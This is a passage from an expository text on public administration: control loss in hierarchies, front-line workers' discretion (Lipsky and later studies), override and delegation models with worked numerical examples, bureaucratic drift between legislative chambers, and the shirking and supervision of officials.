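Errors also stop accumulating if people correct what they inherit. If each manager removes half of the error in the figure she receives before adding her own, the random errors never grow much beyond a minute, however long the chain, and the managers who each take a minute off never shorten the meeting by more than two minutes. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued in 1980 that effective monitoring could have a similar effect, and that organisations could then grow without limit. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject the argument because monitoring cannot make a copy more faithful than the original. That is true, but a manager in the middle of a chain is correcting somebody else's copy, and she can often consult the original by reading the regulation or watching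 the minister explain it on television.

A second channel works in a similar way. If an order also travels down a separate route of six levels, and each route independently loses 47% of it, both lose the same item 22% of the time. The front line could then recover up to 78% of the order, provided staff can tell which version is right when the two disagree. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulates Williamson's model with 3 to 11 levels to explore remedies of this kind, including dual hierarchies and mentoring.

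Some kinds of control are also passed down more reliably than others. *Transmission Control Through Organizational Hierarchy* draws on 2,363 questionnaires from 215 departments and compares output control, in which superiors judge people by results, with behaviour control, in which they direct how people work. Output control passed through three levels with relatively little loss. Behaviour control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depended on local conditions. A single value of *a* for every kind of instruction is therefore too simple. A minister's target for the number of meetings may well reach the caseworker intact, while the minister's wishes about how to conduct them may be lost at the first level down. The finding concerns only whether managers passed on a style of control, not whether the targets were the right ones.

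### Managers who rewrite the policy

Control-loss models describe managers as passing policy down imperfectly, but managers also change it on purpose. Lipsky's account of street-level bureaucracy said little about this, because he described managers as trying to align front-line practice with the agency's objectives. In a 1981 review, Yeheskel Hasenfeld objected that Lipsky had no evidence that low-level discretion shaped what welfare offices did more than deliberate policy at the top did.

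For *Street-Level Bureaucracy, Management and the Corrupted World of Service*, Evans interviewed ten social workers and five local managers in two teams at an English social services department, one for mental health and one for older people. English law at the time let a local authority choose its criteria for who could receive care, but required it to apply them consistently. Several interviewees said that over the previous year senior managers had told staff to ignore the published criteria and use tighter ones. Local councillors had agreed to this, but nobody wrote it down. Social workers had to turn away people who were entitled to help under the official policy, and colleagues could give different accounts of the unofficial one.

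The original policy had reached the front line intact. The confusion arose because a second instruction, from the middle of the hierarchy, contradicted it. Like a manager checking a message against the original, the social workers wrote to the senior managers as a group, cited the official rules, and demanded that the authority admit to the tighter criteria. The authority withdrew the instruction, and eventually published new criteria and reassessed everyone against them. The public still got a less generous service, but this time the authority had announced it.

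Other changes were harder to resist. Senior managers had issued a huge manual of procedures and then let staff know, through what interviewees called "nods and winks", that they need not follow all of it. Staff had to learn which rules were compulsory, mostly those about money. Evans suggests that this also protected senior managers, who could blame whoever had departed from the manual if something went wrong. This motive is plausible, but he did not interview any senior managers, and 15 people in one authority cannot show how common such behaviour is. The control was also uneven. The mental health team felt that senior managers had largely forgotten about it, while the older people's team felt their control constantly.

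The older people's team worked under a rule known as "two out, one in". Senior managers would not fund a residential home place for someone who qualified until two other places had fallen vacant. An authority that paid for 100 places and saw 30 fall vacant in a year would admit 15 people and end the year paying for 85. According to one interviewee, the authority's own solicitors thought it would almost certainly lose if anybody took the rule to court. Staff disliked the rule but did not challenge it, because they had taken short cuts to get through the work and feared that a court case would expose them. They wanted to wait for a case in which nobody had made a mistake with the forms, but they may have had to wait a long time because the manual was too long for anyone to remember.

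## Why do front-line workers alter the policy they deliver?

The English social workers who stayed away from court had taken short cuts to get through their work. Michael Lipsky argued that almost anyone in such a job would do the same, because nobody could do it the way the public and the agency expect. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) compared police officers, teachers and lower-court judges in American cities. Their training and duties differ, so if they behave alike, the most likely explanation is that they work under similar conditions. Lipsky developed the theory in his 1980 book.

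### Jobs that nobody can do as expected

Front-line workers usually lack time and information. Lower-court judges in big cities handled tens of thousands of cases a year, and often set bail or passed sentence knowing little about the defendant. A police officer who breaks up a fight in a bar may arrest both men because he has no time to find out who started it.

Hiring more staff may not help for long. In *Rationing Services*, a chapter of his 1980 book, Lipsky argued that demand for a free public service has no theoretical limit, and that people ask for help only when they believe they can get it. When Boston set up a programme of "Little City Halls", complaints about services tripled. An office that shortens its queue may therefore attract new applicants until its staff are as busy as before.

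Some of Lipsky's other evidence is weaker. In one survey, just over 1% of Detroit residents said they needed a lawyer for certain domestic matters, while about 40% of clients at legal aid and neighbourhood law offices had originally come about a domestic problem. Lipsky treated this as a sign of hidden need, but the second figure is a percentage of clients, not residents. If one resident in fifty used those offices, the clients who came about a domestic problem would still be less than 1% of residents.

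The public also wants incompatible things from these workers. It expects a judge to give every defendant a full hearing and to clear the backlog. It expects police officers to be impartial, but some residents also want them to drive prostitutes and motorcycle gangs out of the neighbourhood. Teachers have to make up for problems in their pupils' upbringing, which they had no part in. Because so much of the result is outside a worker's control, her superiors find it hard to measure how well she has done.

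Clients can't go elsewhere if they are treated badly. Pupils, suspects and defendants did not choose to be clients, and a benefit claimant who walks out loses his income. A court therefore doesn't lose clients by treating them badly, as a shop would. Lipsky added that clients have little influence over how workers understand their own jobs, so their complaints carry less weight than those of the groups whose opinion workers already care about.

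### How workers cope

Front-line workers cope with unmanageable workloads by developing routines, some of which ration the service. An agency that cannot charge money can still limit demand through delays, confusion or embarrassment. A New York welfare office closed its doors at noon because it had already admitted as many applicants as its staff could process that day. Women who applied for family welfare sometimes had to agree, in an interview with lawyers, to help prosecute their children's father, and many eligible women gave up at that point. Seven New York centres cut their acceptance rate for new welfare cases by 17% after adding paperwork and checking claims more carefully. Because they made both changes at the same time, the figure does not show how many of the people they turned away were entitled to help.

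Workers also choose whom to help properly. A public defender, a lawyer whom the state pays to represent poor defendants, can take only a few cases to trial, so she settles the rest as best she can. A teacher who can't reach all thirty children may take satisfaction in the progress of five. Often workers choose the people who are easiest to help. When drug treatment centres were scarce in the United States, they could insist that patients live in and could refuse those who seemed too difficult. In the early 1970s new funding created many more centres while the number of drug users began to fall, and centres with empty beds relaxed both rules. This suggests that therapy was not the only reason for strict residence, though the centres had called it essential to treatment.

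Other routines save thought. A police officer can't investigate everyone he meets, so he learns signs of danger, such as a way of walking or a lack of respect. Lipsky expected officers to overuse these signs, because a precaution against being stabbed works only if the officer takes it every time he might need it, whereas occasional enforcement is enough to deter speeding. If officers remember a single killing for years, they may keep taking the precaution even if the risk is tiny.

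Lipsky distinguished these simplifications from stereotypes. Workers would have to sort people into categories even in a society without prejudice, but in a prejudiced society the easiest categories to use are often racial. The results can then appear to confirm the prejudice. Suppose officers make 1,000 stops in one district and 200 in another, and 5% of stops in each lead to an arrest. They will make 50 arrests in the first and 10 in the second, and anyone who looks only at the arrests will conclude that the first district needs more patrols.

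Finally, workers lower their aims or redefine the job. A police officer who sees an offence and does nothing may have decided that keeping the peace matters more in his job than enforcing the law. Lipsky thought such private definitions protected workers from a constant sense of failure, and that workers would therefore resist discussing them. The definitions also discourage improvement, because a worker who believes her routine is the best anyone could do has no reason to look for a better one.

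An agency should recruit different people or retrain its staff if workers bring their attitudes to the job, but change the job itself if it produces those attitudes. Lipsky favoured the second view, and pointed to evidence that differences linked to recruits' class backgrounds tend to disappear during training. But he also noted that some of the most idealistic teachers and lawyers quit. Long-serving staff could therefore seem more resigned than newcomers even if nobody's attitude had changed, because the people who minded most had left. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to follow the same individuals for years, including those who quit.

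### From shortcuts to policy

Front-line workers under the same pressures tend to find the same shortcuts. The effects of these shortcuts therefore add up, whereas they would largely cancel if each worker coped in her own way. For this reason Lipsky held that the patterns of practice in a front-line agency are its policies, even where they differ from the legislation.

Suppose each caseworker has 100 claimants, 30 of them nearly ready for work, and five hours a week to spend as she chooses. If she picked claimants at random, each could expect three minutes of extra help a week. If she spends the time only on those who are nearly ready, they get ten minutes each and the other 70 get none. If 1,000 caseworkers do this, 70,000 people get no extra help. A minister who announced this as a rule would have to defend it in Parliament, but no one announced it, and each caseworker may think of it as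 her personal way of working.

Staff and the people they serve can also sincerely disagree about what is happening. In Washington, D.C., school officials defended "tracking", or sorting pupils by ability, as a neutral way to teach them better. Critics said schools sorted them on racial grounds. Lipsky thought staff noticed mainly the need to sort pupils, while the people being sorted noticed mainly the bias in the result. He thought both exaggerated. A few prejudiced teachers could convince many families that the whole system was against them, while officials treated the bias as a correctable fault in a sound procedure.

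Lipsky based the 1969 paper on other people's studies of individual professions and called his conclusions tentative. His examples show that the behaviour occurs, but rarely how often. He did not claim that his conclusions applied to those judges, teachers and police officers who have adequate resources, little to fear and fairly clear expectations. If they rationed and stereotyped just as much as workers without these advantages, his explanation would be wrong.

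### Acting for the person across the desk

Front-line workers talk less about workload when explaining their actions than Lipsky's theory might suggest. For *Cops, Teachers, Counselors*, Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2003) collected stories that police officers, teachers and counsellors told about their work. In these stories, the workers assigned each person they dealt with an identity, such as a deserving client or a "bad guy", and used it to explain what they then did. In the revised edition, Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2022) describe the workers as appealing to moral judgement more than to laws and policies.

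In the usual academic account, called the "state agent" narrative, a worker applies policy and her superiors worry about whether she does so faithfully. In the "citizen agent" narrative, she acts for or against the particular person in front of her. A caseworker acts as a citizen agent when she extends a deadline for a widower because he is plainly doing his best, or when she applies every rule to a man she thinks is a cheat.

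Workers can alter policy without ignoring the state. In *‘Playing the rules’*, Maynard-Moody and Musheno (2022) repeat their earlier point that workers "cannot reject the state-agent role", because their power over other people comes from the state. Maynard-Moody and Musheno also think that researchers who study only discretion miss much of what guides front-line judgement.

Other studies suggest that judgements of worth do affect what people receive. Nothdurfter and Hermans (2018), in *Meeting (or not) at the street level*, reviewed 71 articles from public management, social policy and social work. In one of them, Norma Riccucci found that workers will break or ignore rules for clients they consider worthy. With clients they consider unworthy, they may use the same rules to protect themselves and withhold services. A strict rulebook could therefore widen the difference in what the two groups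 receive, since workers can waive each added rule for one group and enforce it against the other.

Colleagues and professions influence how workers make these judgements. Zachary Oberfield found that new staff influenced by peers and experienced colleagues were less likely to follow rules by default than those influenced by instructors. Lars Tummers and Victor Bekkers reported that police officers, and increasingly social workers, concentrate on sanctions and discipline and are far less inclined to break rules than teachers and health professionals, who see themselves as helpers. Maynard-Moody and Musheno have since added a "knowledge agent" narrative to account for what workers learn from their profession and from experience.

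Professional knowledge can affect who seems to deserve help. In fieldwork with public defenders, Slee's *Of the State, against the State* found that how deserving they considered a client depended partly on the legal strategies they thought they could use. A defender may therefore sympathise with a client because she sees a way to win his case, which is hard to classify as either moral judgement or coping.

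### Observations that would separate the explanations

We can't use workers' own stories to decide between these accounts. Lipsky expected people under strain to adopt a view of their work that they could live with, and believing that they acted for the client is very comfortable. Zacka's *When the State Meets the Street* describes a similar process, in which the pressure of everyday work leads people to settle, often without noticing, for a narrow idea of their responsibilities. His types are the indifferent official, the enforcer and the caregiver. If he is right, even devotion to clients can be partly a product of strain.

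Recording who gets the extra time would be more informative. A caseworker might have to choose between a rude claimant who could start work next week and a likeable one who is ill and will need months of help. If she is mainly coping, she will favour the rude claimant, because he will soon be off her list. If she is mainly acting for deserving people, she will favour the ill one, even though he makes her week harder and her figures worse. Most real cases are less useful for telling these motives apart, because the pleasant claimant with a good record is often also the quickest to help.

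Researchers could also change only the workload. If caseworkers stereotype because they are overloaded, halving their caseloads should make them rely on stereotypes less and spread their attention more widely. If they are acting on firm views about who deserves help, they will probably give the same people even more attention. The drug treatment centres changed as Lipsky's theory predicts when pressure on their beds eased, but their managers needed to fill beds to keep their funding, so the case provides little evidence about how individual workers choose.

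To measure the effect of colleagues, an agency could randomly assign recruits to strict and lenient teams with equal caseloads. Oberfield's finding suggests that the recruits' behaviour would diverge, and workload could not explain the difference. The agency could also handle some claims by post. Lael Keiser's research, which Nothdurfter and Hermans include, suggests that officials' assessments of clients may matter less in agencies where officials and clients never meet. If the same staff made fewer exceptions when deciding the same claims on paper, that would support the citizen-agent account.

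The explanations can all be partly true. A caseworker's workload may determine how many exceptions she has time to make, while her moral views, training and colleagues determine who gets them.

### A caseworker with a limited number of exceptions

An override is a decision to depart from a standing rule or recommendation in a particular case. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) examine when a caseworker should override if she can do so only a few times, because housing places are scarce or her manager will tolerate only so many overrides. They assume that she wants to do as much good as possible, as a citizen agent might, but must work under the kind of scarcity Lipsky described.

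In one model, two households arrive in each period and compete for one place. The rule gives it to the household in greater need. Sometimes the other household would benefit more, and overriding the rule then produces a gain equal to the difference between their benefits. If the two households' benefits are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the household in less need would benefit more half the time.

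A front-line worker can't use the same override twice, so she should use one today only if the gain is at least as large as what she could expect to gain by keeping it. Let *V*(*t*, *k*) be the most good she can expect to do with *t* periods and *k* overrides left. With *t* periods left, including the current one, her threshold for using an override is *V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1), the value of entering the next period with one more override.

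In the simplest useful example, a worker has one override to use in either of two periods. Each period has a 50% chance that an override would help, and when it would, every gain between 0 and 10 is equally likely. In the second period she has nothing to save for, so she will use a remaining override for any gain. Saving the override is therefore worth 2.5 on average, because she has a 50% chance of a gain that averages 5. In the first period, she should override only if the gain exceeds 2.5. The table compares this rule with some alternatives.

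| Strategy | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Always save the override for the second period | 2.50 |
| Use it at the first opportunity | 3.75 |
| Use it in the first period only for a gain above 2.5 | 3.91 |
| Know both gains in advance and pick the larger | 4.17 |

Waiting yields only about 4% more than taking the first opportunity, but it matters more over longer periods. With three periods and one override, the first threshold rises to 3.91 because the caseworker has two later chances to use the override. With three periods and two overrides, it drops to 1.09. The rule implies that a caseworker near the end of her period will use leftover overrides on trivial cases. A careful person would do this if unused overrides expired, though a manager might suspect carelessness.

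In their main theorem, Pokharel and colleagues prove that raising the stakes for everyone does not change how often she overrides, provided that every possible gain is multiplied by the same factor and that gains in different periods are independent. This holds for any number of periods and overrides. Suppose that all the gains are ten times as large, anywhere from 0 to 100. The threshold also becomes ten times as large, at 25, so three-quarters of the possible gains still exceed it and her chance of overriding in the first period is still 37.5%.

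Her behaviour depends on how the gains are distributed. If nine opportunities in ten bring a gain of 1 and the tenth brings a gain of 41, the average gain is still 5 and the threshold is still 2.5, but only the rare large gain exceeds it, so her chance of overriding in the first period falls from 37.5% to 5%. If instead every opportunity brought a gain of exactly 5, she would take the first one, and the chance would be 50%. In simulations with 20 periods and five overrides, Pokharel and colleagues found that the caseworker used most of her overrides late when a few gains were enormous, but used them at a nearly constant rate when gains were fairly similar. Two offices with equal resources and equally conscientious staff could therefore have very different override rates because one of them occasionally handles the case of a family in mortal danger.

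### Homeless services in St. Louis

Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers there placed households either in emergency shelters or in transitional housing, which offered more support and was scarcer. The caseworkers had no scoring formula, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice by training a small decision tree, a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions, to predict each placement from 34 facts about the household. They counted a placement as an override when it differed from the prediction, which happened in about 21% of cases.

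Overrides changed with the number of vacancies. When 4.4 more households than usual (one standard deviation) had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a household to a shelter against the prediction were 19% lower. The odds of the opposite override, into transitional housing, were about 10% higher, though that estimate was marginally significant. When more households than usual had left the shelters, caseworkers made more overrides into shelters and fewer into transitional housing. This fits the threshold rule, since a vacancy makes an override easier. The researchers call it only a consistency check, because anyone who thinks discretion responds to scarcity would predict the same thing.

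Caseworkers also departed from the prediction more often on Mondays and in October. The odds were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday, and departures were more common in October, when the federal financial year begins, than in most other months. In the model, caseworkers use their overrides early when the gains are fairly similar across cases. But the researchers warn that ordinary schedules could produce the same pattern. For example, a household that has waited all weekend may be in worse shape by Monday, and the decision tree may predict such cases badly. The researchers could not observe the gains, so they could not check whether caseworkers saved their overrides for the cases where they mattered most.

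The estimate of discretion also depends on how complicated the routine is assumed to be. With trees of two questions, 23.4% of placements counted as overrides, and with six questions 19.7% did. The baseline is also built from what caseworkers usually did, so if most of them had steered a certain kind of family towards the shelters because of a shared stereotype, the tree could have learned the stereotype and counted those placements as normal. The method can detect a caseworker who departs from her colleagues' habits, but it can miss the shared habits that Lipsky was mostly concerned with.

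## When is it worth delegating to someone whose aims differ?

A minister who thinks caseworkers are too generous could replace their choices with a fixed rule. The rule would end the generosity, but it would also stop caseworkers from using what they know about each claimant. Economists study this trade-off with models of a principal and a better-informed agent whose aims differ slightly from the principal's.

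An agent has hidden information if she knows something about a case that the principal doesn't, such as whether a claimant's back can stand warehouse work. Her conduct in an interview is a hidden action if nobody observes it. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, uses the economists' term "moral hazard" for the risk that an unwatched agent will behave badly. The textbook remedy is to pay her by results and inspect her work now and then. Delegation models usually leave payment out, because it is often impractical, and are used to work out which choices the principal should let the agent make.

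### A caseworker who gives £50 too much

Suppose a caseworker gives claimants money for work clothes, tools and fares. The amount her department would consider right for a claimant is equally likely to be anywhere between £100 and £300, and only the caseworker can tell what it is. She would always like to give £50 more than that.

In units of £100 above or below £200, the right amount, which economists call the state of the world, is uniformly distributed between −1 and 1. The caseworker prefers an amount higher by *b*, her bias, which is 0.5 here. The department's loss is the square of the error, so a mistake twice as large causes four times the loss. According to *Relational Delegation* (Alonso and Matouschek, 2004), Bengt Holmström introduced problems of this type in 1977, and Nahum Melumad and Toshiyuki Shibano found the best rule for the uniform case in 1991.

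If the department pays everyone £200, the error can be anything between −1 and 1, and the loss, measured as the average squared error, is 1/3. If it lets the caseworker decide, the error is always *b* and the loss is *b*². Full discretion is therefore better than the flat payment when *b* is below 1/√3, or about 0.58, which means she overspends by less than £58 a claimant. At a bias of 0.5, the loss under full discretion is 1/4.

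A ceiling of £250, or 0.5, does better still. When the right amount is below £200, the caseworker wants to give less than £250, so the ceiling doesn't affect her and the loss is still 1/4. When the right amount is above £200, she pays exactly £250. That is off by £50 for someone who needs £200 or £300 and by less for everyone in between, and the average loss is 1/12. Half of the claimants are in each range, so the overall loss is 1/6.

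Bounded discretion works best because the ceiling blocks her largest payments but still lets her use her information to set the smaller ones. Without the ceiling, she would give some people £350, more than anybody needs. In this example, the ceiling never causes a larger error than she would have made on her own. A floor would not help, since she never wants to give too little.

The best ceiling is 1 − *b*, the average of the states in which she hits it. She then chooses freely with probability 1 − *b*, at a loss of *b*², and hits the ceiling with probability *b*, at an average loss of *b*²/3. The expected loss is therefore *b*² − 2*b*³/3.

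| Bias | Loss with flat payment | Loss with full discretion | Best ceiling | Loss with best ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (£10) | 0.333 | 0.010 | £290 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 (£25) | 0.333 | 0.063 | £275 | 0.052 |
| 0.5 (£50) | 0.333 | 0.250 | £250 | 0.167 |
| 0.75 (£75) | 0.333 | 0.563 | £225 | 0.281 |
| 1 (£100) | 0.333 | 1.000 | £200 | 0.333 |

A caseworker with a bias of £75 does worse than a flat payment if she has full discretion, but better if she has a spending ceiling. With a bias of £100, half the range of possible needs, she would always spend up to the ceiling, so delegating to her has no benefit.

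The £250 ceiling produces some decisions that look absurd. If a claimant needs £300, the caseworker and the department both think £250 is too little. Kleiner (2022), in *Optimal Delegation in a Multidimensional World*, explains that the department should keep the limit anyway, because the caseworker would choose higher amounts too often if they were allowed. A single case like this therefore doesn't show that the limit is a mistake.

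### Why not just ask her?

With a bias of 0.5, letting the caseworker decide under a ceiling halves the department's loss, but asking her what each claimant needs and then setting the amount itself gains the department nothing. If she may report only "high" or "low", and the department at first takes these to mean above and below £200, it would pay £250 for "high" and £150 for "low". She would then say "high" for anyone who needed more than £150. Once the department noticed, it would pay less for both reports, and she would say "high" for anyone who needed more than £125. This continues until she says "high" about everybody and the department is back to paying £200 to all.

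Delegation depends on the department keeping its promise not to interfere. If a caseworker awards £220, the department can work out that the right amount was £170, and it will be tempted to cut the award. If it gives in, caseworkers will start choosing figures with the cut in mind. Alonso and Matouschek show that a principal who deals with a long series of agents can resist this temptation for the sake of future cooperation. A principal who is too impatient for this should offer a short menu of options instead of a range.

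### How far the result depends on the assumptions

A ceiling is the best rule for many patterns of need besides the uniform one. Alonso and Matouschek (2008), in *Optimal delegation*, showed that letting the agent choose within an interval is optimal when her preferences are close enough to the principal's. But their earlier paper describes cases where the principal should fix the decision. For example, if most claimants need very little, a generous caseworker will overpay nearly all of them, and the department may do better to ignore what she knows.

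The 0.58 figure depends on squaring the error. If the loss were proportional to the error, a flat payment would lose 0.5 on average and full discretion would lose *b*, so the break-even bias would be 0.5. *Random Cap* (2026) treats squared loss as mainly a mathematical convenience and constant bias as the more restrictive assumption. Real caseworkers may be generous to widowers and harsh to men they suspect of cheating, and a single ceiling does not limit harshness.

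The department may also not know how common each level of need is. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Delegation without Priors*, look for the rule with the smallest worst-case loss. A ceiling no longer helps by this standard, because the caseworker still overpays people with small needs by her full bias. The best rule offers a low standard payment and a range of much higher ones, with nothing in between, and the department draws the limits at random. The gap stops her from adding a little to the standard payment for people who need no more than the standard. By their formula, rescaled to the claimants here, this rule lowers the worst-case loss from 0.25 to 0.24 at a bias of 0.5, and from 1 to 0.67 at a bias of 1. An agency would find it hard to explain to two claimants with identical needs why their cases had different limits.

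A caseworker usually decides about many people, so the department has a better option. Kleiner examines rules that link these decisions, such as fixing the total and letting the caseworker divide it. Suppose she has two claimants and must spend exactly £400. She would like to overpay each of them by £50, but with the total fixed, the best she can do is give more to whoever needs more. The average loss per claimant is then 1/6 whatever her bias, because the only remaining error comes from the two together needing more or less than £400. With ten claimants and £2,000, the average loss falls to 1/30. The fixed total works this well because she wants to overpay everyone by the same amount. If she favours claimants she considers worthy, as many front-line workers do, she can pay them more by giving the others less.

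### An agency between two chambers

Legislatures face a similar problem with agencies, except that a legislature has more than one decision-maker. Suppose air pollution policy can range from 0 (no control) to 1 (very strict control). One chamber wants 0.3, the other wants 0.6, and they compromise on a law at 0.45. The agency that must carry it out prefers 0.8.

The agency can move policy to 0.6 and keep it there. The stricter chamber now has exactly what it wanted, so it will block any bill that would restore 0.45 or punish the agency. If the agency went all the way to 0.8, both chambers would want to reverse it. But the stricter chamber would then accept anything between 0.4 and 0.8, so the new law would probably fall between 0.4 and 0.6, not necessarily at 0.45.

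Political scientists call this movement bureaucratic drift, which the textbook chapter *Delegation* (2013) describes as the possibility that policy ends up different from what the legislature wanted. The argument comes from *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989), in which McCubbins, Noll and Weingast worked through a version with the US House, the Senate and a president who can veto bills. They concluded that even perfect monitoring would not let the original coalition restore its bargain. Their example assumes that the agency and the politicians deal with each other only once, and they acknowledge that repeated dealings could turn out differently. The example also leaves out courts, which might enforce a clear law at 0.45 without a new vote.

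The size of the drift depends on how far the chambers disagree. If both had wanted 0.45, they could have reversed any departure from it, so the agency would have had no discretion. An agency can therefore gain discretion when the people above it disagree, even if no one grants it.

McCubbins and colleagues recommended using procedures to control agencies before they decide. When the US Congress revised the Clean Air Act in 1977, it made the Environmental Protection Agency keep a fuller written record and state its intentions and reasons more clearly. Requirements like these give advance notice to the groups a law is meant to benefit, who can then complain to politicians. Political scientists call such complaints "fire alarms", and with them politicians don't have to inspect agencies constantly. In the two-chamber example, though, an alarm that sounded after the agency had moved to 0.6 would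 achieve nothing, because the stricter chamber would prefer the new policy and would not help reverse it. Procedures therefore have to give the favoured groups influence before the agency decides.

Some evidence suggests that administrative procedures often fail to keep agencies in line with politicians' aims. *Administrative Procedures and Political Control of the Bureaucracy* examined public comments on a reform of the fees that Medicare, the US health programme for older people, pays to doctors. The agency responded more to doctors who expected to lose from the reform than to those Congress had meant to help. In a survey of US state administrators, Neal Woods found that where agencies had to carry out analyses such as cost-benefit tests, officials thought elected politicians had less influence over the rules. The survey measured perceptions, and states may demand more analysis where politicians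 were already weak. Still, neither result fits the theory that procedures strengthen political control.

### Laws that are vague on purpose

Legislatures write vague laws, even though agencies may drift from what legislators intended, partly because nobody can foresee every case. *Legislative Allocation of Delegated Power* (Stephenson, 2006) lists other reasons that scholars have proposed: legislators may want someone else to take the blame for unpopular choices, want opportunities to help constituents who run into trouble with an agency, or be unable to reach a stable agreement.

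Legislators also gain little from writing detailed laws if they trust the agency. In the caseworker model, a ceiling reduces the loss from full discretion by 2*b*³/3. When the bias *b* is 0.5, the reduction is 0.083, but when it is 0.1, the reduction is less than 0.001. Drafting limits takes time and bargaining, so a legislature that nearly agrees with an agency has good reason to leave the details to it.

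*Delegating Powers*, by David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran, tested this idea on the US Congress. They expected Congress to give the executive less discretion under divided government, when the president's party does not control Congress. Postell (2023) summarises this line of research as finding that Congress delegates broadly to officials who answer to the president when one party controls both branches, and narrowly to officials insulated from him under divided government. In *Deliberate Discretion* (2002), John Huber and Charles Shipan compared legislatures and argued that politicians write more detailed statutes as their aims diverge from those of the officials who will apply them. A chapter of the book, *The Design of Laws across Separation of Powers Systems*, reports that their case study of Michigan confirmed the importance of divided government.

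These tests use party control as a stand-in for bias because it is hard to measure what agencies want. Clinton, Bertelli and colleagues (2012) estimated the positions of officials and agencies on the same ideological scale as politicians, which should allow more direct tests. Party control may also mislead as a stand-in. Lavertu (2013) reanalyzed data that researchers had used to show the effect of divided government and found that public attention to an issue predicted delegation far more reliably than divided government did.

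Vagueness in statutes is at least partly a choice. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Statutory Delegations and Detailed Instructions* (2025) examines the statutes behind major US regulations in two separate years and argues that Congress can write detailed instructions and often has. The foundation campaigns against broad agency powers, but its evidence counts against the claim that legislators delegate only because they lack the staff to write the details themselves. It doesn't establish that Congress could write detailed laws on every subject.

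### Working, shirking and sabotage

The caseworker in the delegation model always does her job, even if she gives too much. In their 1997 book *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage*, John Brehm and Scott Gates asked what happens when an official might not do her job. In their terms, she works if she puts effort into the policy, shirks if she withholds effort, and sabotages if she acts against the policy. She may shirk because she wants an easier day or because she objects to what the policy requires.

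A supervisor has limited power over hidden actions like these. If he observes one meeting in a hundred, the penalty for wasting a meeting must be a hundred times what a purely selfish caseworker gains from it to deter her. By this reasoning, most unobserved officials should shirk. Brehm and Gates used surveys of US federal employees and evidence on how police officers and social workers spent their time, and found that most officials worked hard most of the time. Supervision explained less of the variation in their effort than their own preferences and the influence of their peers did.

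In a national US survey reported in *Shirking and Motivations in Firms* (Minkler 2002), 82.7% of respondents said they would very likely keep an agreement to work hard even if their employer could hardly monitor them. They ranked moral reasons highest, followed by interest in the work, peer pressure and then rewards, though people may flatter themselves when they answer such questions. *Worker Responses to Shirking under Shared Capitalism* reports that most employees believe they can easily tell when a colleague is shirking, which may help to explain why peers matter. Employees were most likely to act when they saw shirking in firms that involved them in decisions or teams and shared profits or ownership with them, though a benefits office has no profits to share.

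Close supervision can also cause the behaviour it is meant to prevent. Akerlof and Kranton (2008) cite a steel handler called Mike, who wanted to swear at his foreman but dented the steel instead. They also note that without strict monitoring, workers tend to set their own group norms for output, which managers may also dislike.

Brehm and Gates's finding does not prove that supervision is useless, because supervisors probably spend the most time on the staff they trust least. Close supervision and poor work could therefore go together even if the supervision helped. Experiments that randomly vary autonomy or incentives avoid this problem. But if the finding is right, choosing and training staff works better than watching them, and the table of losses supports the same conclusion. For a caseworker with a bias of 0.5, the best ceiling reduces the loss from 0.25 to 0.167, whereas recruiting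 someone with half the bias and giving her full discretion reduces it to 0.063.

### Zeal, several masters and unclear goals

A recruiter who looked only for a small bias could still choose badly, because people who care about a mission often know more about it. Suppose a committed caseworker has a bias of 0.3 but always knows the right amount, while an impartial one knows only whether it is above or below £200. The department's loss is 0.083 with the impartial caseworker, compared with 0.09 with the committed one under full discretion and 0.072 under the best ceiling. The simple model also assumes that the agent already has her information. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole argue that agents show more initiative when they have more real control over decisions, though the principal loses some control. A tight ceiling might therefore lead a caseworker to stop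 gathering information.

Political scientists often assume an "ally principle", by which a politician delegates to whoever shares her views most closely. Feinstein and Nou, in *Strategic Subdelegation*, found that US political appointees hand authority to like-minded civil servants, especially in the last months before the other party takes over. They do this to preserve their views under a successor who disagrees. But *The Importance of Bureaucratic Hierarchy* shows that the ally principle can fail when an agency has several levels. For example, if front-line staff always add £30 to whatever amount their manager wants, a minister might do better with a manager who wants £30 less than the minister does.

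Most agencies also have several principals, who may disagree about the goal or neglect to check whether the agency is pursuing it. Gailmard's *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making* models several legislators who can each pay to audit an agency, but whatever one of them learns reaches the rest. Each then has a reason to leave the auditing to the others, and together they can audit less than they would all like.

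All these calculations require a principal who knows what he wants. If the department has no settled view of what a man with a bad back should get, the caseworker's bias in his case is undefined, and no ceiling can be correct. Bendor and Moe (1985) built an alternative in Simon's tradition, in which agencies, politicians and interest groups know very little and adjust to what happens instead of calculating the best move. Their model describes government more realistically but gives no simple formula for how much discretion to grant.

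## Is departure from the executive's goal always a failure?

In delegation models, every departure from what the principal wants is a loss. Scholars of policy implementation argued for much of the 1970s and 1980s over whether governments should see departures the same way. Top-down writers started with a government decision and asked how far officials had carried it out. Bottom-up writers started with the people who deliver a service, and many thought officials could improve a policy by departing from it.

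### The view from the top

In *The Policy Implementation Process*, Van Meter and Van Horn (1975) define implementation as action aimed at objectives set by an earlier policy decision. They judge an agency by whether it delivers the services that decision called for. Following the political scientist Herbert Kaufman, they give three reasons it might not: officials may not know what their superiors want, may be unable to do it, or may refuse.

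Officials who are confused about a goal can easily appear to be refusing to carry it out. Title I of a 1965 US education law gave states money for disadvantaged children but did not specify which programmes qualified. According to a federal official, at least one state defined a disadvantaged pupil as one who lacked skills in art, music and physical education. It tested its pupils, found that nearly all were disadvantaged by this definition, and spent the money on those three subjects. State officials across the country had expected the law to give schools general aid, and a widely distributed list of permitted programmes had left out the requirement to target the money. Congress later clarified its intent, and the federal education office rewrote its regulations to require programmes in basic skills such as reading and mathematics. The state then changed its criteria. This case supports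 the top-down view, because the departure began with an unclear instruction and a clearer one ended it.

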